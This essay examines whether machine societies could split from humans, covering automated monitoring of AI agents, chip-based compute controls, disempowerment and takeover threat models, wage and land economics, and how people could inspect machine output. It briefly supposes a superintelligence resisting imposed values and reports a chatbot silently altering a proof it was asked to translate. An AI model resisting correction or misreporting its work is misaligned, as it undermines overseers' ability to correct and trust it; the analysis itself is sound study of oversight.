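AI companies are a natural place to look for early signs, because they can use their own products first. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. It uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

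Claude led less than 1 percent of this work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At least 90 percent of the work had reached AL3 (AI does large parts of a task under close human direction) or AL4, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. The models might overrate Claude's contribution or credit it with tasks that employees had largely solved before writing them down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A constant error would distort the index's level more than its trend, but the models and the records may both have changed between February and August.

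Human supervision at this scale also relies on machines. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Employees also supervise their own agents, so people saw other cases too.

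More recently, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI assistance explained much of the change. The estimate may not apply to messier work that is harder to grade. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

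Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. According to his summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outside researchers have few other figures for comparison. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

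The index measures who does the work, which is only the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Researchers who delegate a quarter of their work to Claude may gain influence if they use the time to direct more projects. Disempowerment would be clearer if a company could lose its human researchers without slowing down, or if its managers approved the AI's proposals because they could no longer judge them.

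## The case against separate machine societies

Some writers who want to stop machine societies from forming apart from people would refuse to build machines that could run a society by themselves. Others would build such machines but tie them so closely to human life that the two never separate. Nobody has tried either approach on machines of that kind.

### Machines that lack one property

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without human direction), generality (working across many subjects) and intelligence (performing intellectual tasks well). People have all three, so a machine that also had them could replace people entirely. Aguirre uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine that matches the best humans in all three, and he thinks it would amount to a second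 species on Earth.

Aguirre proposes that companies build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the properties. A self-driving car, for example, acts alone but can only drive. A personal assistant that ran many kinds of errands alone would also qualify if it were not very capable. So would a system that knew more than any expert but only answered questions, leaving people to act on the answers. He compares Tool AI to a chainsaw, which can injure its owner, and AGI to a pet tiger, which is dangerous by nature.

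Aguirre acknowledges that the properties are hard to keep apart, because improving a machine in one tends to improve it in the others. Suppose a company sells a highly intelligent system that only answers questions. A customer could write a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next, carries out the answer and reports the result. The system would then be autonomous in practice. Aguirre suggests training some systems to have little ability to plan, or making them avoid questions about what action to take.

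Aguirre doubts that people could build AGI and control it. Developers hope that each generation of AI will help align the next. He compares this plan to a fern that charms a six-year-old into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, who does the same, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will look after the fern only if its executives happen to care about ferns.

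One argument against separate machine societies is that people would lose the ability to correct them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, even if people stay alive and prosperous. Delegating work to machines does not disempower people in this sense while they can still overrule the machines, replace them or change the arrangement. An engineer can stop using a tool that gives bad advice, but if a machine society in the asteroid belt started building something dangerous, people on Earth could only ask it to stop.

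### Enforcing the limits through chips

Aguirre would enforce his limits mainly by controlling computing power. Anyone can copy software and send it abroad, but advanced chips are scarce and very hard to make. ASML makes all the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

Governments would require reports on any model that used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total, or 10¹⁸ per second. They would forbid models that used more than 10²⁷ in total or 10²⁰ per second, and could adjust these figures later. When Aguirre wrote, no trained system had reached 10²⁷ operations. He roughly estimates that running a model at 10¹⁸ operations per second takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the speed limit would correspond to about 100,000 chips.

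The chips would help enforce the rules. Each would hold a secret key for signing messages, which would let an inspector check its location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed reply within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the inspector. A chip could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Or it could stop after a fixed amount of work until a regulator renewed its licence. Several governments could share control over renewals if the chip required signatures from, say, three out of five of them.

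For systems below the computing limits, legal liability would discourage companies from combining high autonomy, generality and capability. Developers of a system with all three would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove they were at fault, and in some cases their executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this stricter standard by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or under sufficient control. Aguirre wants these rules first because regulation is slow. The European Union's AI Act, for example, came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. Licences would follow, and developers of the most capable systems would have to give numerical safety guarantees before building them.

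The computing limit would weaken as programmers found more efficient methods. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, 10²⁷ operations would achieve about as much after five years as nearly 10²⁹ do today. Governments would have to lower the limit to about 10²⁵, the original reporting threshold, to hold capability steady. As hardware got cheaper, the rules would also come to cover smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips. Aguirre acknowledges both problems and presents the plan as a way to gain time.

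### Why states and companies might not stop

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in December 2026 that not building superintelligence is the only acceptable plan he knows of. He believes every other alternative to handover is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. He sums up the position of most AI companies as "The Plan is No Plan". He says they know that people do not want a handover, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about doing something democratic with help from wiser AIs.

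This is an argument by elimination, so one good alternative would defeat it. Mowshowitz says he would welcome one. Separation does not look like a strong candidate, because it would probably depend either on a guardian AI, which is close to handing over control, or on trade that machines might stop needing.

The strongest objection to a ban is that whoever stops building will lose to whoever continues. Firms would face this pressure from companies like the one Dean Ball describes, which has no people and outcompetes rivals that wait for human decisions. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo's remark that some people in AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. A law that bound all of them would solve that problem within one country. Mowshowitz also reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has called for the government to obtain reports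 on how much of AI development companies have automated. Such reports would at least show a government what it was trying to limit.

Competition between states is harder to stop. Aguirre argues that racing for AGI is a mistake even for the winner, because AGI would absorb power instead of granting it. He notes that armies have chosen not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. But he concedes that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing technologies they strongly want. America and China would therefore each have to decide against superintelligence first. A treaty would then reassure each that the other was not cheating, and inspectors would need the cooperation of only a few large chip companies.

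This reply depends on how confident governments are that they can keep control of a superintelligence. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at 100, losing control at −1,000, and the present situation at 0. If nobody else is racing, it should race only if it thinks its chance of keeping control is above 91 percent. But if a rival will probably build one anyway, staying out might be worth −500, and the government should then race at any chance above about 45 percent. Verification can therefore stop a race between governments that are fairly worried about losing control. It can do little to stop a government that is confident of keeping control, and the temptation to break the limit would be greatest for systems only slightly above it.

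Ball raises a different difficulty in Hyperdimensional. He says most attempts to explain how people could stay in charge beside vastly superhuman machines assume that AI is a mere tool without real understanding, and he considers this a form of denial. Aguirre does not assume this. His machines would remain tools because people had limited them, so the limits would have to last as long as people wanted to stay in charge. He does not rule out controllable AGI later, or even letting machines run the world, if people everywhere have a real part in the decision.

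Waiting would also delay cures for disease, a drawback Aguirre acknowledges. He argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of a safe AGI built later, whereas a disastrous one could not be undone. But people who died during the delay would miss those benefits, as would people who died during the delay to 2040 that the AI Futures Project recommends.

### Humans who change too

Writers who want humans and machines to stay joined think one-sided control will eventually fail. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence might resist values that people impose on it, and that human values will have to change as society does. They propose that humans and AI shape their values together. They quote Bostrom's comparison of humanity's future under superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose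 fate depends more on us than on them, but say that people can still shape the machines, whereas gorillas had no way to shape us.

Zeng and colleagues' plan has an external and an internal part. Externally, automated tests would find where an AI's values differed from human ones, trace the cause and correct it, and humans would make the final decisions. Internally, developers would give the AI a sense of self, the ability to understand other minds, and empathy. The internal part is modeled on the evolution of mammals, in which care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and wider groups. Zeng and colleagues admit that an AI that understands other minds can also deceive them better, so they want both parts together. The comparison with mammals is weak at its starting point, parental care, which evolved because offspring carry their parents' genes. An AI has no such genetic reason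 to care for people.

The strongest objection to sharing values in this way is that the weaker partner may make nearly all the changes. Suppose human and machine values start some distance apart, and each year people move 9 percent of the remaining gap towards the machines while the machines move 1 percent towards people. They eventually agree at a point nine-tenths of the way to where the machines began. Each year's adjustment would look like a reasonable compromise, so people would be absorbed without objecting.

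Zeng and colleagues can reply that humans would keep the ultimate decision and that the plan includes ethical red lines. This helps if people use that power early, while their judgement is still independent, but less so after decades of adjustment, especially since the plan also expects the process to correct human biases. Still, people's values have always changed through contact with others, and few would want to preserve those of 1700. Changes would be more clearly a loss if one side could plan them without the other noticing.

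The historian Dagomar Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, also wants people to adjust, partly for the machines' sake. He asks what we owe to our possible "synthetic descendants", and sees disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the way people exploit increasingly capable machines. He thinks these echoes matter even if machines can never think as people do. He argues that alignment should help machines understand what, or perhaps who, they are, and not enslave them. He suggests this could give humanity a bright future in a world it shares with more capable minds.

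One difficulty for Degroot's case is that developers partly create a machine's needs. Colonised peoples had interests before any empire arrived, but a company could train an AI to want more computing power and then ask the public to respect that want. The case is stronger for needs that an AI would have regardless of its owner's preferences, if researchers could identify any. Ball agrees with part of the case, accepting in Hyperdimensional that machines trained on nearly the whole written record are in some sense heirs to human civilisation. But he bases human primacy on people having built that civilisation, so greater intelligence would not entitle machines to take it over.

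People could also join the machines physically. According to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes, Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors" and has backed technology that would connect brains to computers so that people keep an advantage. Merging also carries a danger of absorption. If the machine half of a merged mind worked 100 times as fast as the biological half, the biological half would do about 1 percent of the thinking. Merging might not keep everyone together, either. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 427*, describes a scenario in which people may merge with machines and leave the planet, upload their minds, or stay on Earth unaltered. Machines watch over them all, and humanity has divided much as Bernal expected.

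### When mutual benefit would last

Supporters of close ties believe separation would cost both sides their shared interests. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, tries to work out mathematically when those interests would keep a joint society stable. He starts from biology, where species that help each other can become exploiters when conditions change. In his account people rely on AI for prediction, memory and physical help, while AI relies on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. He scores each pair of a person and an AI by how well they meet each other's needs:

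compatibility = ½ × (how well the AI meets the person's needs + how well the person meets the AI's needs)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying the result by the amount of contact gives the strength of the tie between them. Strong ties can make a society unstable, because each side's growth feeds the other's. Chakraborty proves that the society will settle into one state, wherever it starts, if

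weakest restoring force > strongest mutual reinforcement

The restoring forces are governance, penalties for conflict, and limits on each side's own growth. Closer ties therefore require stronger governance. But the proof guarantees only that the society settles, and it could settle into a state that is bad for people.

Chakraborty also simulated a simplified version of his model from 1,225 starting points, with different levels of governance and AI development. It ended in coexistence in 52.5 percent of cases, AI domination in 40.5 percent, and a state with little benefit to either side in 7 percent. Runs that started with advanced AI usually ended in domination. These figures are not real-world probabilities, because he chose the range of starting points and did not estimate the settings from data. They also cannot illustrate his proof, because under the proof's condition every starting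 point would lead to the same result.

In a separate comparison, the coexistence score was 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. Too much governance prevented domination but held back AI development, and the society took 85 units of time to recover from a shock to its institutions, compared with at most 7.4 under moderate governance. Chakraborty concludes that governments should not simply maximise control. However, the score counts AI development as a benefit, so a policy like Aguirre's would score badly by definition.

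The model is least informative about machines that no longer need people. If an AI met all of a person's needs and wanted nothing in return, the pair would still score ½, and the benefit would count for both sides. The equations also assume that society as a whole always moves towards a higher level of coexistence, so no machine can gain by lowering it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, one side can gain by attacking the other, so their model is a better test of whether mutual benefit would protect the weaker partner.

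If humans and machines had no contact, neither side's success would add to the other's. In Chakraborty's equations, removing contact also makes the stability condition easier to meet, unless the machines reinforce one another too strongly. The equations therefore support the claim that people would give up benefits by living apart from machines, but not the claim that living apart would be unstable.

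## Could a human economy survive beside a machine economy?

People who lived apart from machines would still have to feed, house and supply themselves, possibly while competing with machines for land and electricity. Economists have studied the closely related question of what people would earn once machines could do every job. No economy has reached that point, so their answers come from models, and they depend heavily on who owns the land and the machines.

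### Trading with a better producer

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it, even if someone else can make it faster. Suppose a person and a robot can each make either of these in a day:

| | Meals | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 2 |
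| Robot | 12 | 24 |

The robot is better at both cooking and making tools, but it gives up two tools for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a third of a tool. A person who works alone and splits the day evenly gets three meals and one tool. A person who cooks all day and trades three meals for three tools has three meals and three tools. The robot's owner gains too, because the robot would have given up six tools to cook those three meals.

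*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a LessWrong post, applies this reasoning to AGI, since even a very capable machine cannot do two jobs at once. One reply was that robots might cost a twentieth as much as people, so any company that kept its human staff would go out of business. In the example, a person cooks half as many meals as a robot, so if a robot costs $2 a day to run, no kitchen will pay a person more than $1 a day. That dollar still buys six meals, because robots have also made meals cheap.

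The danger comes from the cost of ingredients, which the table leaves out. Ingredients take land, water and energy to produce, and if machines outbid people for farmland, a cook might have to spend the proceeds of five meals on the ingredients for six. Ricardo's principle shows that people do at least as well by trading as they would without trade, but it assumes they keep the resources they need to produce anything. A person with no land would starve without trade, so even a starvation wage counts as a gain from trade.

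Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds that machines would remove an old floor under wages. When wages fell too low in a purely human economy, people starved, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. If machines can replace workers, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett expects new technology to hold wages up for many years, but not forever, because even 1 percent annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

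Horses are a common precedent. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but they keep far fewer than they did before the car. Horses also never owned their pasture, so they had nothing to live on once their work lost its value.

### When machines buy the land

A simple model shows how much land matters. Suppose a human economy produces

output = *L*⁰·⁷ × *T*⁰·³

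where *L* is labour and *T* is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is 0.7 × (*T* ÷ *L*)⁰·³. If machines buy 90 percent of the land and the number of workers stays the same, the wage falls to 0.1⁰·³, or about half its old level. If they buy 99 percent, it falls to about a quarter. To restore wages, productivity would have to double in the first case and quadruple in the second, which would take about 35 and 70 years at 2 percent a year.

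Landowners do much better because land becomes scarce. The table sets the original human income at 100 and assumes machines pay the same yearly rent per acre as people pay for the land they still use.

| Land that machines take | Workers' income | Landowners' income | All human income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 90 percent | 35 | 150 | 185 |
| 99 percent | 18 | 754 | 771 |

People as a whole become richer, but those with only their labour to sell become poorer. Everyone would gain if each person owned an equal plot of land.

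The gain also depends on how people sell. Suppose machines buy 90 percent of the land one field at a time, each at the current price. The first owners sell before land is scarce, so the payments add up to the equivalent of only 50 a year, equal to the human economy's loss of output. Landowners then have 65 and workers have 35, and people as a whole are no better off. Leases with regular rent reviews would avoid this, because owners who leased early would also benefit when rents rose.

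A ban on selling or leasing land to machines would keep workers' income at 70 and landowners' at 30. Workers would earn 35 more than under the lease in the second row, and landowners 120 less. A government could instead allow the leases and tax landowners 35 to compensate workers. Workers would still have 70 and landowners would have 115, but workers would depend on a state that no longer needed their labour. The ban would protect them without yearly payments, but it would have to cover the use of land as well as its ownership. Otherwise a farmer could keep the title, cover the fields with solar panels and sell the electricity to machines, leaving just as little land for food.

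The exponent of 0.3 is the share of human income that goes to landowners, and it may be too high. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the share of world income that goes to all natural resources at about 5 percent. With an exponent of 0.05, losing 90 percent of the land would lower wages by only 11 percent, and losing 99 percent would lower them by 21 percent. But that share reflects a world in which people still have most of the land. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for lost land, but no amount of labour can grow wheat without sunlight. For food, the loss could therefore be much larger than the formula predicts with either exponent.

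The model also leaves out what people could buy from machines. If machines grew food in less space and sold it cheaply, people might be able to buy more food than before even if their wages halved.

### If machines could do all work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens in the long run if computers become able to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can keep growing only if the amount of bottleneck work keeps increasing, but it can grow with a fixed amount of supplementary work.

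He finds that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. If people alone supplied something essential, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and it would soon be worth having machines make more of it. In the earlier example, a large enough population of robots would make both tools and meals. This need not contradict Ricardo, who is often thought to have shown that each side should specialise.

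Wages then depend on the cost of computing. If $3 of computing could replace an hour of a nurse's work, no hospital would pay the nurse more than $3 an hour. Labour's share of all income can be no larger than

human computing power ÷ (machine computing power + human computing power)

Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that people might eventually build. For eight billion people, these estimates imply that labour's share of income would be less than one part in 10²⁶. People would not necessarily be poor, since a tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income.

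Restrepo even argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because they could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce everything in the old way. Such a zone would be a human domain under autarky, so if his argument held in general, people could always afford to live apart. But he assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If land or energy is scarce too, the zone has to compete with machines for it, and wages can fall as they do in the land model. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that combined wages and land income would still rise. The second reply matches the table above, where total human income rises to 185, but workers who own no land could still be worse off.

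In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar objection about materials, space and energy. They also doubt that workers would gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated. And computing power might not grow as Restrepo assumes. Yearly improvements in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If computing stayed expensive, employers would keep people in many jobs that machines could technically do.

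*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to full automation, with machines taking over increasingly complex tasks. Automation crowds people into the tasks that remain, which lowers wages. Building more machines raises wages, because those remaining tasks become the scarce part of production. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which process is faster.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
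|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

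Korinek and Suh use "collapse" to mean that wages fall until a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work. Their scenarios assume that people can produce more of everything except labour. When they add a resource in fixed supply that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25 years. Automating research can raise wages again, but they have not modelled that effect together with the fixed resource.

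Their results suggest that a human domain could protect wages by limiting automation within its borders. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that slowed automation after year 14 would keep wages growing exponentially. The economy would give up little output at first, but eventually almost all of what it could have produced. The domain would then be tiny beside its neighbour, which could outbid it for anything both wanted.

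Trammell and Patel are more concerned with who owns the machines. They argue that capital and labour have depended on each other until now. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so hands became more valuable as people accumulated hammers. In their view, once robots can use hammers, capital no longer depends on labour, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital rises towards 100 percent.

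Hanson's retirees could live on their assets in such a world, but many people have none. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022. The poorer half keep about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which are of little use to a machine economy. Homeowners would not gain much from a land boom either, because most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Farmers and large landowners would therefore gain the most in the land model.

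To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. A land tax would be easier to collect, because nobody can move land abroad, but it cannot raise more than natural resources earn. Robot factories could move anywhere, including international waters and outer space, where no country could tax them. Countries would therefore lose this tax base if the machines went to live elsewhere.

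In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that the argument combines several questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. If capital stays concentrated but the tax works, people could still live well. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) estimates that a "small sliver" of rapidly growing output would be enough to share the prosperity with workers whose labor loses its market value.

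### Would people keep buying from people?

Even if machines could do everything, customers might still want a human nurse, potter or singer. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people value partly for the human struggle and achievement. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

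In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what customers pay for. He compares this with how workers moved from farms to factories and services as food became cheap and people spent more of their income on other things. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But these figures come from a time when machines could not offer cheaper versions of most of those services.

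In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print, but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people liked the same paintings less, and thought they were worth less, if they believed AI had made them. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

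What people say they would pay is weak evidence, and a market experiment with real money found no premium for human work. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, while another AI instructed the same agent without human help. In the first study, buyers paid an average of $0.47 to play a game the AI had designed alone and $0.37 for one a person had designed. Professional designers also did worse than the AI, although both they and the amateurs had expected to beat it. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. The gap between those two figures is small enough to be due to chance.

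The games experiment is the better guide to cheap digital products because buyers spent real money, but it is less useful for judging care or live performance, where the customer meets the provider. AI also wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing between human and machine direction. They might have valued something made by hand more highly. Restrepo doubts that demand for human workers would last even in care. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best in the world and was always available, or would deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. Parents probably wouldn't refuse the treatment, but they might still want a person to sit with the child. This suggests that human company could keep its value even where human expertise lost it.

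How much income this demand could support depends on what people earn from outside the human economy. Let *R* be the money that flows in from the machine economy as rent, dividends or public payments, and let *h* be the share of their income that people spend on one another's work. Each payment becomes someone else's income, so

total human income = *R* ÷ (1 − *h*)

If outside income, *R*, is 100 and people spend 40 percent of their total income on one another, that total is about 167, of which 67 is wages. If *R* falls to 10, total income falls to about 17 and wages to 7. If *R* is zero, people can buy nothing from machines and must live on what they make for each other. Demand for human work can spread outside income among many people, but it cannot replace that income. Moravec saw this when he described robots that never buy human services. People could still choose self-sufficiency, but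 they would need enough land to feed themselves.

A rich machine economy could support a lot of human work if people owned it. Suppose its owners reinvest 80 percent of all income and spend a third of the rest on human services. Workers would then receive about 7 percent of total income, compared with well over half today. If output had also grown a hundredfold, workers would still earn about ten times what they do now. But if the machines owned themselves and wanted no human company, this income would disappear.

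### What would settle the question

The price of land and electricity near data centres could give an early sign of competition between people and machines. Researchers could compare prices there with prices in similar places without data centres, and check whether the gap lasted after companies had time to build new power stations. A brief rise would only show that supply was slow to catch up. If prices kept rising faster than local wages for a decade, residents would be losing out in the way the land model describes. The share of world income going to natural resources would show whether this was happening more widely. Trammell and Patel see few signs that it is rising from its present 5 percent.

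Economists could test the predictions about automation by tracking labour's share of income, which has historically ranged between 60 and 80 percent in developed countries. A fall far below that range during rapid growth would support the predictions of Restrepo and those of Trammell and Patel, but it would not show that people were becoming poor. To find that out, statisticians would need to track how many hours a worker with no property has to work to pay for a month's food, housing and power. They would also need to know how much of the machine economy ordinary people owned, since a household with enough shares could live well even as its wages fell.

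Demand for human work is easiest to judge where customers can already buy a good machine alternative. If customers who know which is which keep paying more for human teachers, carers and musicians for years after machines match them, Imas's relational sector could support many people. If that premium shrinks as the machines improve, human work will provide little income, and people will have to live on what they own or on what others give them.

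## Could humans follow what a machine society does?

People who lived on rent or dividends from a machine economy would want to know whether the machines were paying what they owed and intended to keep paying. People in a self-sufficient human domain would still want warning of dangers beyond its boundary. Three obstacles could keep people from finding out. Machines may act too fast for anyone to respond, they may produce so much that people can read only a fraction of it, and they may use concepts that people lack. In the last case, even an expert with unlimited time to study a single document could not understand it.

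### What summaries, samples and interpreters could do

Suppose a machine society records all its decisions and opens the record to human inspectors. The inspectors could read summaries, check a random sample, or rely on AI interpreters that read the record and explain it.

| Obstacle | Summaries | Sampling | AI interpreters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Explain events afterwards | Finds problems afterwards | Could respond in time, but people would no longer be making the decision |
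| Volume | Help if the writer leaves out nothing important | Finds common problems and misses rare ones | Could read everything |
| Missing concepts | Put a familiar idea in place of the missing one | Gives people more examples they cannot understand | Could teach any idea that people are able to learn |

Simple arithmetic shows how far sampling goes. If a share *p* of all decisions breaks the rules, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one breach is

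1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one decision in 100 is a breach, inspectors need to read about 300 decisions at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding a breach, but if the rate is one in a million, they need to read about three million. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked roughly one agent decision in 47,000, so someone who read 300 of those decisions at random would have had less than a 1 percent chance of seeing a blocked one. Sampling also works only if inspectors recognise a breach when they read it.

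### Trading faster than people can react

Stock markets gave an early example of machine activity that people could not follow as it happened. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched price records from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They counted an event when a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent, and found 18,520. A chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that she is in trouble, so the fastest events were over before a human trader could have reacted.

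Fast trading also has benefits. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that trading algorithms remove pricing errors and make it easier to buy and sell, but also cause price spikes and crashes. Regulators have continued to allow the algorithms but limited what they can do. Since 2013, American exchanges have blocked trades at prices too far from a share's average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5 percent. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

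People set these limits in advance, computers apply them at machine speed, and the pause gives people time to look. But a fall of 0.8 percent is well inside the limit, so many of the events that Johnson's team counted would not trigger a pause. Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. Still, the method deals with speed fairly well when people know what they want to prevent and control the exchange. They would not control an exchange that a machine society ran for itself.

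### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts address 372 open problems, and that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of them and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

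OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification.

If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, the whole batch would take about 28 years of work. Some 330 experts could finish it in a month, so mathematicians could cope with a single release of this size. But a similar release every month would keep all 330 busy indefinitely, and the computing required, three hours per result, would not prevent a company from releasing that many.

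Mathematicians can reduce the work by choosing what to read. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) sorts 188 of the papers into 103 groups by subject and marks the groups that have computer-checked proofs. A specialist in graph colouring can go straight to the few papers that matter for her work. This sorting depends on people knowing which questions are important, and they knew here because mathematicians had posed the problems. Inspectors of a machine society would find it harder to sort decisions about problems that machines had chosen for themselves.

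### What a computer-checked proof establishes

OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the problems, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. A small program called the kernel tests each step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. People therefore don't have to trust the AI that found the proof.

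They do have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the batch. The check is easy in some cases. One result is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. The paper on this result is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is only nine lines and uses a standard definition.

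A successful check also does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot replaced this with the correct factorisation, and its code passed the check.

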